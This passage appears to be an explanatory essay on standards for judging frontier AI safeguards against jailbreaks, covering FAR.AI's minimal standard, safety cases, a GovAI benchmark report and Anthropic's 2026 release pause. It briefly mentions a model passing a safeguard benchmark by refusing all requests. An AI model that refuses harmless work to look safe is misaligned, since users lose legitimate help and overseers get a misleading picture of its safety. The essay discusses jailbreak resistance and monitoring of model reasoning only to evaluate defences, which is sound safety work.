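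In FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026 alongside its leaderboard, Timm and colleagues instead list common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. They ask developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination works reliably. The requirement covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Developers can choose how to meet it, but FAR.AI recommends layers that back each other up, such as monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning, classifiers that inspect its internal activity, and separate input and output filters.

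This standard avoids the hardest estimates, such as how many terrorists will use a model or how much harm one breach would cause. Other companies already run defenses that stop these attacks, so a developer can't argue that the requirement is impossible. A model that fails has a weakness that better engineering could fix. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for public purchases or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

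The leaderboard tests models against this standard, so the standard's 75% requirement and restriction to static attacks apply here too. FAR.AI acknowledges these limits and calls the standard a floor, since passing it does not show that a model is secure. A floor based on what competitors already do may also be too low if the whole industry's defenses are inadequate. The standard is therefore better suited to rejecting a model than to approving one.

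A safety case is an alternative that can in principle justify approval. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can include factors that a threshold on p leaves out. A developer could combine the breach rate under adaptive attack with the chance of detection, the number of answers an attacker needs and the severity of the harm, and show which of these estimates the conclusion depends on. A safety case could also justify different decisions for different users. A model with a p of 0.2% might be too dangerous to release to the public but acceptable for a hundred vetted researchers whose work the developer monitors.

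Safety cases are attractive because they are flexible, but this also makes them easy to skew. Every estimate is open to argument, and the people making the argument usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Timm and colleagues chose a minimal standard partly because it is much simpler to set, whereas full safety cases require deep risk modeling and stringent testing. Outside review helps if reviewers can see the raw counts, including failed tests, and if someone has to act on their objections.

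*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including how often those safeguards block harmless requests. That would expose a model that passes by refusing everything. Developers would judge each major form of deployment separately and tighten the requirements as models became more useful to an attacker. The report also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results for filters, access controls and monitoring, and show which kinds of attacker a deployment could withstand. Someone would still have to decide how a strong result on one layer offsets a weak result on another.

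Anthropic made such a decision in 2026 without a public threshold. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, disclosed in the November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

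The pause is separate from the six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. That delay applies to the initial training of Anthropic's next model and is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

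Requiring more of the classifiers as models improve is consistent with how expected harm is calculated. If a new model makes each breach ten times as damaging, the breach rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected harm the same. A fixed limit such as 1 in 20 doesn't adjust for the greater damage. The pause is also evidence that a company relying on judgment will sometimes hold a model back even to its own disadvantage. Critics of vague standards have reason to doubt that companies will do this.

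But the quoted passage gives no breach rate, number of attempts or false alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers fell slightly short or failed badly. They also won't know whether a later release follows from better classifiers, a lower standard or a lucky retest. Anthropic could make this clear by publishing the target and test plan before the next round of testing, and every result afterward.
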